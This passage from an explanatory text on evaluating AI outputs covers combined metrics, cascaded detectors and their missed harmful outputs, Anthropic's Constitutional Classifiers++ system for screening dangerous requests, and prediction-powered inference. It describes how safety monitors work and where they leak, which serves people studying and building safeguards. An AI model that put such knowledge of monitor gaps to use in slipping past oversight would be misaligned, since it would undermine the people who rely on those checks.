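Metrics can also add information to a judgement. Devic and colleagues got better results from combining trace length with a model's stated confidence than from using either alone. The safeguard in the SimpleQA test also combines a metric with a judgement, because it measures agreement between samples but needs a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But weighting votes by confidence gave no reliable improvement in Althoubi's study, so each combination needs its own test.

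The most common combination is a cascade, in which a fast check examines every output and passes suspicious ones to a slower check. Suppose the 1,140 alarms from the earlier example go to a judge that flags 90 percent of the harmful outputs and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 144 harmful and 49 harmless outputs, which raises precision from 14 to 75 percent. But it can't catch the 40 harmful outputs that the first detector missed, and it misses 16 more, so 56 of the 200 harmful outputs now pass.

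Anthropic describes such a system, designed to stop people from getting dangerous help from its models, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Lightweight classifiers screen all the traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones. The complete system also uses the model's internal states. It needed about a fortieth of the computing of a classifier that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. The low refusal rate shows that the system seldom blocks harmless requests, but Anthropic has to have people attack it to find out how much harmful help gets through.

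Combining automatic scores with a small number of human judgements can also give a more precise estimate than the human judgements alone. The international network's guidance suggests prediction-powered inference, a method that uses human labels to correct an automatic estimate. Suppose an LLM judge rates 82 percent of 10,000 answers as true. Experts check a random 400 of them and find that 75 percent are true, while the judge rated 79 percent of the same 400 as true. The judge's figure was 4 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 78 percent.

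The correction removes the judge's average bias, even if nobody knows its cause, as long as the sample is random and the experts are right. If the judge often agrees with the experts on individual answers, the corrected figure is more precise than an estimate from the experts' 400 labels alone. If it rarely agrees, the simple version of the method can be less precise than that estimate. The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't show which of the 10,000 answers are false.
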